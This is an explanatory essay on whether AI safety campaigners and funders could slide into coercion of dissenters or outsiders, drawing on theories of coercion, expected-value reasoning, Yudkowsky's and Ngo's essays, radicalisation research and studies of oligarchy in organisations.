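# Could AI safety movements become coercive? Organisational structure and the record of earlier reform movements

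## What counts as coercion by a movement, and who makes up the AI safety movement?

The AI safety movement is the loose collection of researchers, funders, online forums, campaigners and protest groups who work to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them think the catastrophe could be human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers who did most to spread that view, wrote in TIME in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards. The passage appears in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article about the movement's failure to reach ordinary people.

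The reasoning behind the claim is roughly as follows. Companies train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so even the builders do not fully understand how a system works and cannot guarantee what it will do. If such a system became better than people at planning and science, and pursued aims that conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it, even if nobody had intended harm.

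People who fear that AI will cause human extinction disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen. Laiba Rehman, a student in Leicester, thinks it could happen within two years and has put her astrophysics degree on hold to try to prevent it. Ginnia Cheng interviewed her for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026. Others think the emphasis on extinction is wrong. Transformer quotes a Brookings Institution complaint that AI safety discussion often favours abstract future scenarios over harms that already fall on marginalised communities. It also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

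A person who accepts the claim has a strong reason to want others to stop building such systems, and perhaps a reason to want doubters to keep quiet. Coercion means getting people to act or stay silent by threatening or imposing harm or penalties rather than by persuading them, so wanting these outcomes or arguing for them is not coercion.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent philosophical work on coercion starts from an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Suppose that a funder learns that a researcher on its payroll is about to publish a criticism of its strategy. On Nozick's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives in slightly simplified form, the funder coerces the researcher if and only if all of these conditions hold:

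- the funder aims to keep her from publishing;
- it communicates a claim to her;
- the claim indicates that, if she publishes, the funder will bring about some consequence that makes publishing less desirable to her than not publishing;
- she finds the claim credible;
- she does not publish;
- part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Under the fifth condition, a threat that fails is only attempted coercion. If the researcher publishes anyway and loses her money, Nozick would say that nobody coerced her. Some later philosophers, including Grant Lamond, drop this requirement and treat coercion as something the coercer does, whether or not it works. This view is more useful for judging a movement, because punishing a member who speaks out may deter the others.

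The conditions also leave open how a threat differs from an offer. "If you publish, we will not renew your grant" has much the same structure as "if you hold off, we will renew it". A threat would leave the researcher worse off if she refuses, and an offer would leave her better off if she accepts, compared with what Nozick called the baseline. Kiener explains in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Nozick had two baselines in mind, the course of events one would normally expect and the course morality requires.

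What normally happens and what ought to happen are usually the same, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example. An owner beats his slave every morning, and one day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave will do some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the man. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

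The solution works less well for the researcher. If the funder has renewed her grant every year, she can expect the money, but her moral right to it is doubtful. Under Nozick's rule, her preference determines the baseline, and she will naturally prefer the one on which the money keeps coming. Any grantee with a record of renewals could then call a refusal a threat.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book became the standard work on the subject, relied on morality instead. He argued that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and that it coerces her if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This distinguishes an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" from one who says "do your job or I will fire you". But someone who sincerely believes he is preventing extinction will probably also believe that his threats are rightful, and can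 then tell himself that they are not coercive. A neutral definition, like the one given above, avoids this problem. Under it, a robber with a gun and a police officer with a gun both coerce, whether or not either is justified.

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) makes a more basic criticism, that Nozick and his followers studied the pressure the victim feels and neglected the power the coercer holds. Anderson imagines that Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Whether Smith can coerce Jones depends on facts missing from Nozick's list, such as whether Jones can lock the car in a garage or do as much damage to Smith in return, and whether the police or the courts would deter Smith. If Jones could easily have dismissed the threat but paid anyway, we might reasonably deny that Smith had coerced him.

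Anderson's account includes direct physical restraint, which Nozick left out because a person in handcuffs makes no choice. It also counts fewer economic threats. Anderson argues that refusing to deal with somebody is coercive when one party, or a few acting together, can shut that person out of something crucial such as employment or housing. He thinks this is fairly rare, and that in other cases such threats amount to inconvenience. Whether the researcher is coerced therefore depends largely on how many other funders would pay for the same work. The account gives less guidance on borderline cases. Anderson suggests that social disgrace might qualify as a coercive power, and leaves each case to be judged by how closely it resembles locking somebody up.

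### Three routes to coercion

A movement can penalise its own members, intimidate or use force against outsiders, and persuade a state to pass laws that the state then enforces.

Penalties on members are the least visible of these. A sanction is a penalty for dissent or for breaking rules, such as expulsion, lost funding or lost work. Dissent here means open disagreement with a group's aims, tactics or leaders by someone inside it or close to it. Many sanctions are an ordinary part of belonging to a group. The philosopher Craig Carr gives the example of a coach who threatens to pull a player out of the game unless he sticks to the plan. The threat does not make the player less free in any interesting sense. A member who knew the rules on joining and can leave easily is in much the same position, but one who would lose her income and most of her friends by leaving is not. John Stuart Mill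 thought that for people who depend on the goodwill of others, opinion could be as effective as law, and that men might as well be in prison as "excluded from the means of earning their bread". He added that social intolerance leads people to disguise their opinions but does not root those opinions out.

Outsiders, such as a company's engineers or a critic in the press, never agreed to the movement's rules, so the example of the coach can't justify threatening them. Ordinary laws against assault, harassment and extortion protect them.

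Campaigning for a law is persuasion. The coercion comes later, when officials fine or imprison people who disobey the law, and it needs a different moral test. On a neutral definition, every law backed by a penalty is coercive, including the law against theft, so calling a proposed AI law coercive does not show that anything is wrong with it. A law can also increase some freedoms by restricting others. The threat of jail for thieves restricts the freedom to steal, which makes it possible for everyone to own and trade things.

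Philosophers have long given the power to coerce to public authorities, partly to deny it to everyone else. Aquinas held that it belongs to the whole people or to some public person, and Locke wanted the state to protect individuals from those who would kill or rob them. A law should therefore be judged by whether the power behind it is legitimate. John Rawls and Arthur Ripstein both use that word for the justification of coercive political power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. Legitimacy depends on whether the proper authority made the law, whether its supporters can justify it to the people who must obey it, and whether officials stay within the powers it gives them. A private group that threatens an engineer lacks legitimacy, however good its cause, because nobody authorised it and no court reviews its decisions.

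A law can be unjust even if a parliament passed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even mostly just governments are likely to enact some bad laws. This is a reply to William Edmundson, who argued that, on a moralised account of coercion, a just state's threats of punishment are not coercive at all. If he were right, there would be less reason to watch the people in power.

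### Six cases

An open letter asking AI companies to pause is not coercive, because the signatories give reasons and attach no penalty. Philosophers usually don't count mere disapproval as coercion. A letter could still be used to coerce people inside the movement if an organiser let colleagues know that anyone who declined to sign would lose their job.

Whether boycotts are coercive is disputed. Radzik (2017), in *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice*, considers four things boycotters might be doing: avoiding complicity, speaking in protest, punishing, or coercing. People who cancel a chatbot subscription because they do not want to fund its maker are avoiding complicity. People who promise to come back once the company stops training larger models are making a conditional proposal that fits Nozick's list quite well. But no company has a right to anyone's business, and scattered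 customers have little of the power that Anderson requires, so an ordinary consumer boycott of a large AI company is probably not coercive.

*Dissidents and Innocents* sets a higher standard for justifying a boycott when it coerces members of the boycotting group who reject its grounds or doubt the tactic. An AI safety group that punished members for taking jobs at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) would have to meet that higher standard.

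Whether public shaming of an employee counts as coercion is also disputed. *Everyday Punishment*, Messina's review of Radzik's book on social punishment, repeats Radzik's observation that almost no one had examined which everyday forms of condemnation are permissible. Mill would have counted shaming as coercion, since he wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", but stricter definitions exclude it. Most real cases depend on the details. Campaigners who name an engineer and harshly criticise his published work are still trying to persuade. If they tell him to resign or they will ring every future employer, they have made a demand and threatened to harm him if he refuses. Publishing his home address goes further, because it invites others to harm him.

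The withdrawal of a grant is the hardest of the six to classify from outside, because funders can have different motives for it. A funder that stops paying because the work was poor or its priorities changed is not coercing anyone. It is coercing the grantee if it uses the money to keep the grantee silent and the grantee has no other source of funding. Where past behaviour has made a powerful party's wishes well known, people comply without hearing a threat, and the only sign of coercion may be the absence of criticism.

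A blockade is coercive. Protesters who sit across an office entrance physically stop people from entering rather than trying to persuade them. Nozick's list would exclude this unless the protesters also made a demand, which is a good reason to prefer Anderson's account here. The coercion may be slight if the police clear the entrance within an hour. Many people think some blockades are justified, and they can hold that view while accepting that blockades are coercive.

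A threat of violence is coercive on every account, though Nozick would call it only attempted coercion if the target did not give in. It may work even when the person making it could never carry it out. Anderson describes the bluffer as a kind of free rider on the credibility of people who have used force before. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and officers reportedly found a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses in the suspect's backpack. After such an attack, an anonymous threat to another executive is more credible than it would have been a month earlier, whoever sends it.

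### The parts of the movement

Research bodies study the dangers of AI and possible remedies. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky works, the Center for AI Safety, and METR, which tests what AI models can do. They have the same power over dissenters as any employer, which is to refuse to hire them or to dismiss them. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after making him its director of public engagement, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. This was a penalty for speech, but it is easy to defend because an organisation can hardly keep a spokesman who talks like that.

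Much of the field's early money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Funders can refuse to make a first grant or to renew an existing one. Many of the field's leading figures share donors, according to Transformer, so money refused by one donor may be hard to find elsewhere.

The best-known forum is LessWrong, the home of the rationalist community, which first developed many arguments about AI risk. Its moderators can remove posts and ban users, and its readers can downvote comments. A bad reputation among those readers could hurt anyone who hopes to work in the field more than a ban would.

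Lobbying and advocacy groups, such as Humans First, try to win over politicians and build coalitions. They can leave a dissenter out of meetings and withhold introductions to officials. They also have the movement's most direct path to state coercion, though they face rich opponents such as Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours the AI industry and has reported raising more than $75 million.

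Protest groups include PauseAI, which wants to halt development of artificial general intelligence until effective regulation is in place, and Stop AI, a separate group. They can remove people from volunteer roles or online channels, and they are better placed than a research institute to block a door or harass an employee. Their numbers are small so far. A march called Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

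Some people who hold this belief work at frontier AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Rehman helped organise an emergency protest in response. Concerned staff can shun a colleague who disagrees with them or speak against the colleague's promotion. They are also more exposed to penalties than most, because their employer can dismiss them.

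The movement's close ties to AI companies make its motives harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI was founded partly because of worry about AI risk. Richard Ngo, a researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said in a survey of 17 AI safety experts that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust stated motives when acting on them tends to have the same results as deliberately seeking power.

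No single body governs the AI safety movement. "AI safety right now is islands," Sherman told Transformer. No leader can order or forbid coercion across the whole movement, and no one can expel a person from all of it. But a bad reputation may follow a dissenter from one group to another, because their members attend the same conferences and apply to the same donors.

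## Why might people trying to prevent a catastrophe turn to coercion?

### The argument from stakes

A funder or organiser does not need bad motives to start threatening people. Someone who sincerely wants to prevent human extinction can get there by arithmetic, using what might be called the argument from stakes:

1. Extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people.
2. Anything that makes extinction slightly less likely therefore saves many lives on average.
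3. A particular threat or penalty would make extinction slightly less likely.
4. The harm to the person threatened is tiny by comparison.
5. The threat is therefore justified.

Suppose the researcher who is about to criticise her funder's strategy has written a paper arguing that a safety test the movement wants governments to require does not work. The funder believes the paper would weaken support for the law, and guesses that preventing its publication would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. It warns her that it will end her grant if she publishes. The threat would suppress one paper and perhaps end one career, but it appears to save 8,000 lives, one millionth of the world's 8 billion people.

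The 8,000 is an expected value, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. On the funder's figures, the threat will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody.

The funder has also assumed that nobody will find out about the threat. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it becomes public. If it does, the paper circulates anyway, so the benefit disappears. Politicians also trust the movement less, which raises the risk of extinction by one in a million.

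| Outcome | Probability | Lives saved in expectation if this happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat stays secret | 30% | 8,000 | +2,400 |
| The threat becomes public | 70% | −8,000 | −5,600 |
| Total | 100% | | −3,200 |

The same act now loses 3,200 lives on average. When the possible gain and the possible loss are equal, the threat does more harm than good if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the possible loss were ten times the possible gain, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

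High stakes multiply the harm from a mistake as well as the benefit of a success, so they don't determine whether coercion is worthwhile. This is still true if we count future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 lives, even if humanity never settled space. He concluded that cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On his figure, the funder's threat would save 10 billion lives if it stayed secret, but with a 70% chance of exposure it would lose 4 billion on average.

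In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes Bostrom's calculation and argues that such estimates are inflated. He starts with cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any point over a very long future. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives corresponds to about a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below roughly two in a million per century. Inflated estimates matter here because the harm to the researcher stays the same however many future people the funder counts, so a large enough count makes almost anything done to her look negligible.

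The worked example is also a poor safeguard against coercion, because its result depends on the chance of exposure. If that chance were 40% instead of 70%, the threat would save 1,600 lives on average, and the calculation would favour making it. The same reasoning would justify threatening more people if the funder were good at keeping secrets.

The table leaves out several considerations, most importantly whether the paper is right. If the test does not work, suppressing the paper could raise the risk of extinction even if the suppression stays secret, because governments would rely on a useless test. Other researchers who hear about the threat may keep their own criticisms to themselves. The researcher also has a claim not to be threatened, and under many moral theories, the funder may not override that claim for a minute change in probability. Finally, nobody can measure a change of one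 in a million, and the funder made up that number while having an interest in the answer.

### Rules for people who can't trust their own calculations

In 2008, long before AI safety had much money or influence, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that people run on "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors often gained by taking power, and those who sincerely believed they were doing it for the good of the group may have been especially successful. We may therefore have inherited a tendency to see ourselves as morally better than the people in charge, and then to behave as they did once we replace them, without ever planning to. A would-be leader feels only that he ought to be in control. He would probably feel that way whether or not it were true, so the feeling is weak evidence that he should be.

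Yudkowsky's remedy is to write rules against the behaviour that the bias produces, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He deliberately made no exception for cases where breaking the rule would help. If the rule covered only acts that seem beneficial, people would reply that their own act really is beneficial.

He still regards this as reasoning about consequences. He argues that people who let themselves think the end justifies the means tend to produce awful results, so they should not think that way. He does not claim that the prohibitions are true in themselves, and says he would not apply the principle to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates.

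Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky argued that people cannot reliably correct for this bias by redoing the calculation, because the same bias can affect the correction. If the funder cut its estimate of the benefit by 90%, say, and made the threat because the answer was still positive, it would be relying on the same unreliable reasoning. Yudkowsky also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for looser rules, and he warned against waiting until one is tempted before deciding whether a rule applies.

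His other reason for firm rules is that some kinds of act occasionally go very badly wrong in ways the person deciding did not foresee. People had told him to lie about the dangers and promise of advanced AI to win more supporters. He thought they had no idea of the risks, because a liar must keep protecting the lie from every fact that might reveal it. Someone who secretly threatens a critic must protect that secret in the same way.

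Yudkowsky did not say that the rules have no exceptions. His example is Knut Haukelid, a Norwegian saboteur who boarded a ferry during the Second World War to destroy a shipment of heavy water bound for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found him and his companions, believed their story that they were fleeing the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning the watchman but decided that a warning might endanger the mission. When the ferry sank, 18 people died and 29 survived. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely would not have got the bomb anyway, but wrote of the decision that "I can't say a word against it".

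This is a serious gap in the argument, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone can compare himself to Haukelid. Haukelid was fighting an occupying army in a war, which no AI safety campaigner can claim. But a movement that allows exceptions has to decide who may declare one, and the people most eager to do so will often be those whose judgement the rule was meant to restrain. In his next post, *Prices or Bindings?*, Yudkowsky asked whether ethical rules are considerations to weigh against others or bind a person whatever the stakes. If they are only considerations to weigh, a threat of extinction can outweigh any of them.

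The rules also have to cover less obvious forms of coercion. Yudkowsky wrote about murder, bank robbery and seizing power, so a funder could follow his rules and still silence the researcher by declining to renew her grant. A rule against using money to punish criticism would protect her, but someone would have to adopt it before the critical paper appeared.

In April 2026, three days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky made a different argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote that unlawful violence would not save anyone, so it doesn't matter how high the stakes are. He compared the would-be attacker to a parent who hopes to cure a child's cancer by killing puppies. If one company closed, its researchers would move to another, and if one researcher disappeared, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would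 not prevent 5% of the deaths. Only a ban that applied everywhere could work, he argued, and violence makes such a ban harder to win because it frightens the public and politicians.

Yudkowsky complained about critics who reject the belief in extinction risk because it could encourage violence. He is right that this is a bad argument, since whether a claim could encourage violence has no bearing on whether it is true. But the danger of violence does give people who make the claim a reason to be careful.

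Some readers found the comparison with puppies unpersuasive. One said that an attacker probably sees an AI executive as part of the cause, so removing him would at least gain time. Yudkowsky's account allows for a slight delay, so the dispute is about whether that delay would be worth anything once the backlash had made a treaty less likely. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky equates lawful force with the state. Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king was breaking, and states can themselves be capricious.

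Even if Yudkowsky is right that violence is ineffective, his argument gives people less reason to avoid milder forms of coercion. Firebombing a house attracts the police and the press, but a threat to someone's grant can silence them without anyone else noticing. The person who makes the threat may never learn what harm that silence caused.

### Does the movement seek too much power?

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety movement provokes distrust by its ordinary behaviour, whereas the worked example treated the loss of trust as an accident that follows exposure. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". His definition does not refer to motives, and he did not accuse anyone of selfishness. He also accepted that getting anything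 done requires seeking some power.

His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AI systems acquire their values, keeping research and models from being released, recruiting school and university students, and giving preference in jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk. None of these is coercion, but the last matters most for dissent. An organisation has good reason to hire people who share its aims. But if most employers and funders in a field do so, a researcher who changes her mind about the danger may have trouble finding work, even if no one threatens her.

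Ngo thought that the community sought power more than most other advocacy groups do, and gave three reasons:

- Its members judge actions by their results more than most people do, and power helps to produce results.
- They feel unusual urgency and responsibility. Many expect the rest of the world to act too late and conclude that somebody needs a central plan.
- The community concentrates on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and its subject is abstract.

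Outsiders resist people who accumulate power, whatever reasons those people give. Ngo thought this was sensible, because many such reasons are excuses invented afterwards. His examples of resistance were public criticism of billionaire funding and of decisions not to release models, journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and the growth of a rival movement that wants faster progress and openly available AI. He expected the struggles over AI to get harder as more people realised how much power they would gain by controlling it.

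Ngo proposed that the community work on legitimacy by informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also wanted it to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. Finally, he thought its members should stop seeing it as their job to *ensure* a good outcome. Someone with that job will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan. When other people push back, that person becomes more worried and seeks still more control. Ngo suggested that members instead make contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates.

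This loop is probably the most plausible psychological route from the argument from stakes to actual coercion. The funder in the example starts with a plan to prevent extinction, not a wish to silence anyone, but her paper gets in the way of that plan.

Many of the readers' objections concerned Ngo's employer, OpenAI, which was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology yet invented. One commenter wrote that OpenAI sought more power than any group of people in history. Another said that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. Ngo added a disclosure of his job and a note that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too. He explained that he had left the companies out because everyone already expects them to seek power. The objection is a good reason to doubt any remedy that would leave the movement too weak to oppose the companies,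 though it does not refute Ngo's claim about the movement.

Others questioned Ngo's comparison of AI safety with other advocacy groups. One asked whether he could be sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought less power, since reorganising all of society around ecology is an ambitious aim. Ngo replied that he had written "most" groups, not all, and that he had identified features that set AI safety apart. Neither side had measured anything, so his claim that the movement is unusual remains an informed impression.

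One commenter objected that the definition was too broad, asking whether someone who goes to a networking event in the hope of finding a job in housing policy is seeking power. Ngo answered that one event is not a pattern, but that somebody who takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people available is plainly seeking power. Another commenter argued that the community was too divided to be accused as a single group. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that Episcopalians have nothing to do with Baptists.

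One argument was about MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, where people had discussed using a controllable AI to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. The usual example was melting all the specialised chips that run AI, though Yudkowsky said this would not really work. One commenter said that private citizens who tried something like this would have to begin with acts amounting to terrorism and might soon need an insurrection, because governments would try to take the AI from them. Others replied that MIRI had mostly discussed what the holder of such a system should do, and that blocking one technology is far short of ruling the world. Ngo thought this distinction would do little to change outsiders' reactions, because they can't verify a promise to use overwhelming power only for a good purpose.

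These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether a less powerful movement could succeed. One commenter wrote that neither of Ngo's main remedies would help much and that preventing disaster would probably require people with the right views in positions of power. He found this unfortunate and wanted any increase in power to come with limits on its use. Ngo suspected that people who expect doom overrate such strategies because human minds are prone to that error. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008.

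A later review on the same forum gave Ngo's essay a score of zero for a different reason. The reviewer did not dispute its facts, but thought AI safety would have become a partisan issue in the United States once it became prominent, however cooperatively its advocates behaved. If so, restraint wins less goodwill than Ngo hoped. It still avoids the damage of being caught threatening a critic, and that damage does not depend on political polarisation.

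### What psychologists have found

Yudkowsky's account of corrupted hardware is evolutionary, and he offers no experiments to support it in his essays. Psychologists have directly studied some related tendencies, mostly in people with no connection to AI.

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested it in Colorado and published the results as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They put 63 people into small groups, some in the liberal city of Boulder and the rest in conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their views before and after. On all three issues, the people from Boulder became more liberal and those from Colorado Springs more conservative. Disagreement within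 the groups also shrank.

One common explanation is that people in a group that leans one way mostly hear new arguments for that side. Another is that they want the other members to think well of them, so they move towards whatever the group seems to admire.

Polarisation is not inevitable. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues described a weekend in 2019 when more than 500 American voters met in mixed groups with moderators and balanced briefing papers. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the questions that had divided them most.

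AI safety groups resemble the Colorado discussions more than Fishkin's weekend, because members choose who they talk to and may discuss little besides AI risk for years. Polarisation could therefore be stronger in these groups than in a study where people met once. But the Colorado study measured opinions, not how people treated those who disagreed. Discussion also tends to strengthen whatever a group already leans towards, so a group whose members dislike force may end up disliking it more. Polarisation is a reason to expect members to become more certain about extinction, but a weaker reason to expect them to punish doubters.

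Research on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits, deals more directly with conflict. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, and ran similar experiments with Palestinian refugees and students. Some participants saw a deal that required their side to give up something important, such as land. Others saw the same deal with either an added material benefit or a symbolic concession by the other side. Among people who held the disputed issue sacred, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic concession reduced it.

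Human survival could become a sacred value for some campaigners. If a company then offered money for safety research in return for dropping their opposition, they might see the offer as an insult. But the reactions of the settlers and refugees may not carry over to campaigners, because the settlers and refugees had lived through decades of violence over land and statehood and were responding to imaginary deals. The argument from stakes also differs from a sacred value because it allows anything to be traded away, including the researcher's freedom to publish. A refusal to harm people for any reason is itself a sacred value, and Yudkowsky's rules are meant to protect that kind of attitude.

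Individual radicalisation is harder to study because it is rare. *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Arie Kruglanski, 2017) compared violent and non-violent offenders among 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Violence was associated with economic setbacks and with social setbacks that might have cost people their sense of importance. It was also associated with having radicalised friends, but not with having radicalised relatives. The researchers interpreted this as support for the theory that some people turn to violence to feel that they matter.

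A movement that tells volunteers they may help to save humanity offers them great significance, which could attract people who badly need it. It may also satisfy that need peacefully, by giving them useful work and colleagues who respect them. The study cannot show which effect is larger. Everyone in it had already committed a crime for a cause, so it provides little evidence of how many ordinary campaigners would ever do so. An association between setbacks and violence also does not prove that one caused the other.

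Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argued in *Understanding Political Radicalization: The Two-Pyramids Model* (2017) that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations, since the great majority of people with extreme opinions never act on them. The number of people who think AI will kill everyone is therefore a poor measure of the danger of violence. The findings about friends suggest looking at whom the most committed members spend time with, which depends partly on how a group chooses its leaders and whom it admits.

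## How does a movement's structure make coercion easier or harder?

Whether a foundation can silence a researcher by threatening her grant depends on who controls the movement's money, whether members can remove its leaders, and what people lose by leaving. Scholars have studied these questions in socialist parties, feminist groups, failing businesses and national governments. Some parts of their theories fit the AI safety movement better than others.

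### Why a few people end up in charge

The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. The party campaigned for democracy and had about a million members at its height before the First World War, but Michels concluded that a small group of officials ran it. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, explains how this happens even when nobody intends it.

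Workers are weak individually, so they have to organise. But ten thousand people cannot meet to settle every question, so they appoint delegates. At first they keep the delegates under close control. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a chief to win four-fifths of the votes, and their representative could not open wage negotiations without written authorisation signed by every member.

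As the organisation grows, its work gets harder, and somebody has to understand labour law, manage the accounts and speak in parliament. The party starts to pay specialists and train them. The Social Democrats opened a school in Berlin for this training in 1906. Eventually the ordinary members cannot judge the specialists' work or replace them at short notice, and most do not want to. Michels estimated that only between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters joined it. Fewer still came to meetings, and about half a dozen people sat on the executive committee. The result is oligarchy, in which a few people control the organisation and the members cannot in practice remove them.

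Leaders in this position can punish critics with little risk to themselves. In 1864 Julius Vahlteich proposed a change to the rules of the General Association of German Workers. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign unless the association protected him from such friction, and the association expelled Vahlteich. Michels thought that threats to resign usually worked because members believed they could not manage without their leaders. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy's parliament gave up their seats after a dispute with the rank and file over a general strike, and all but three won them back.

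Michels also described quieter methods. Party leaders made colleagues they suspected of rebellion give up independent journals and publish only in papers the leadership controlled. In some places they took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, so ordinary members had no real choice.

Oligarchy may nevertheless protect outsiders. Officials with salaries, a treasury and seats in parliament have a lot to lose if the police shut the party down. *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, an encyclopedia entry on Michels's theory, explains that the Social Democrats' elite came to value the organisation for its own sake, no longer as a means to revolution. An AI safety group with paid staff and friends in government would have a similar reason to expel anyone who proposed smashing up a data centre, and could use the same power to do so that the German workers' association used against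 Vahlteich.

Michels summed up his theory as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", which is too strong. He relied partly on the supposed incompetence of the masses and on a German instinct for obedience, and gave little evidence for either. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) still accepts that large parties, at least, tend to fall under the control of their full-time officials. Michels thought that education made members better at keeping their leaders in check. Many people in AI safety have advanced degrees, so by his reasoning they should be harder to control than the workers he described.

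### The printers' union and other exceptions

The best-known counterexample to Michels is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two permanent parties that ran rival candidates for office, and sitting officers often lost. A printer who criticised the leadership had an organised party behind him, so the leaders could not easily treat criticism as disloyalty.

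Lipset and his colleagues attributed this to the printers' circumstances. Many printers worked at night and spent their free time together, often in clubs that the union's leaders did not run, where an opposition could meet and find recruits. Local branches were strong enough to resist the head office. An officer who lost an election could return to a trade with good pay and high standing, so he had less reason to try to stay in office. Lipset and his colleagues thought these conditions were rare, and they were nearly as pessimistic as Michels about organisations without them.

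AI safety researchers share some of the printers' advantages. Other employers want their skills, and they can argue with their bosses on forums the bosses do not run. But a defeated union officer could return to the printing shop with a clear conscience. A safety researcher's most obvious alternative may be a job at a frontier AI company, and she may believe those companies are putting everyone's life at risk.

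Michels also expected organisations to become more cautious as they grew. The sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash disputed this in a 1966 article, arguing that movement organisations also merge, split, disappear and sometimes become more radical. Oligarchy can make a group more extreme if its leaders are more radical than its members and the members are apathetic. Central control therefore restrains violence only when the leaders oppose it.

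Zald and Ash also distinguished inclusive organisations, which ask little of their members, from exclusive ones, which demand a long probation, obedience and much of their members' time. They expected exclusive organisations to split more often. A split may end an internal quarrel, but it can also leave the most extreme members in a group of their own, with no moderates to argue with them.

### Groups without official leaders

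If organisation produces oligarchy, a movement might try to do without officers and rules. Many American women's liberation groups tried this around 1970 because their members associated formal structure with the control they wanted to escape. Jo Freeman, who was active in that movement, thought the experiment had gone badly. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), she argued that any group that meets for long enough will develop a structure, whether or not its members admit it.

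Some members are friends or become friends. They talk between meetings, so they have often agreed on an answer before the group discusses the question. In meetings they listen to one another more closely and interrupt one another less. A newcomer who wants influence needs a friend inside the circle, and whether she finds one depends on her background, personality and free time. A woman with a full-time job was at a disadvantage however able she was.

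Freeman called such a circle an informal elite. She did not think it was a conspiracy, and its members might not want the power they had. But because the group had never given them that power, it had no way to take it back.

She described several ways these groups hurt people. When a second circle of friends threatened the circle running a group, an open argument would have revealed the first circle's control, so it was easier to exclude the rivals by attacking them as, say, communists or lesbians. Because the movement had chosen no spokeswomen, the press picked its own, and members turned viciously on the women it picked. When a group had no particular task, able people with time on their hands began criticising one another's personalities and trying to control one another.

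When a movement expels a member under written rules, she can usually find out what she did wrong and who decided to expel her. If an informal elite drops her instead, she may notice only that the invitations have stopped, and she cannot appeal because officially nobody has decided anything.

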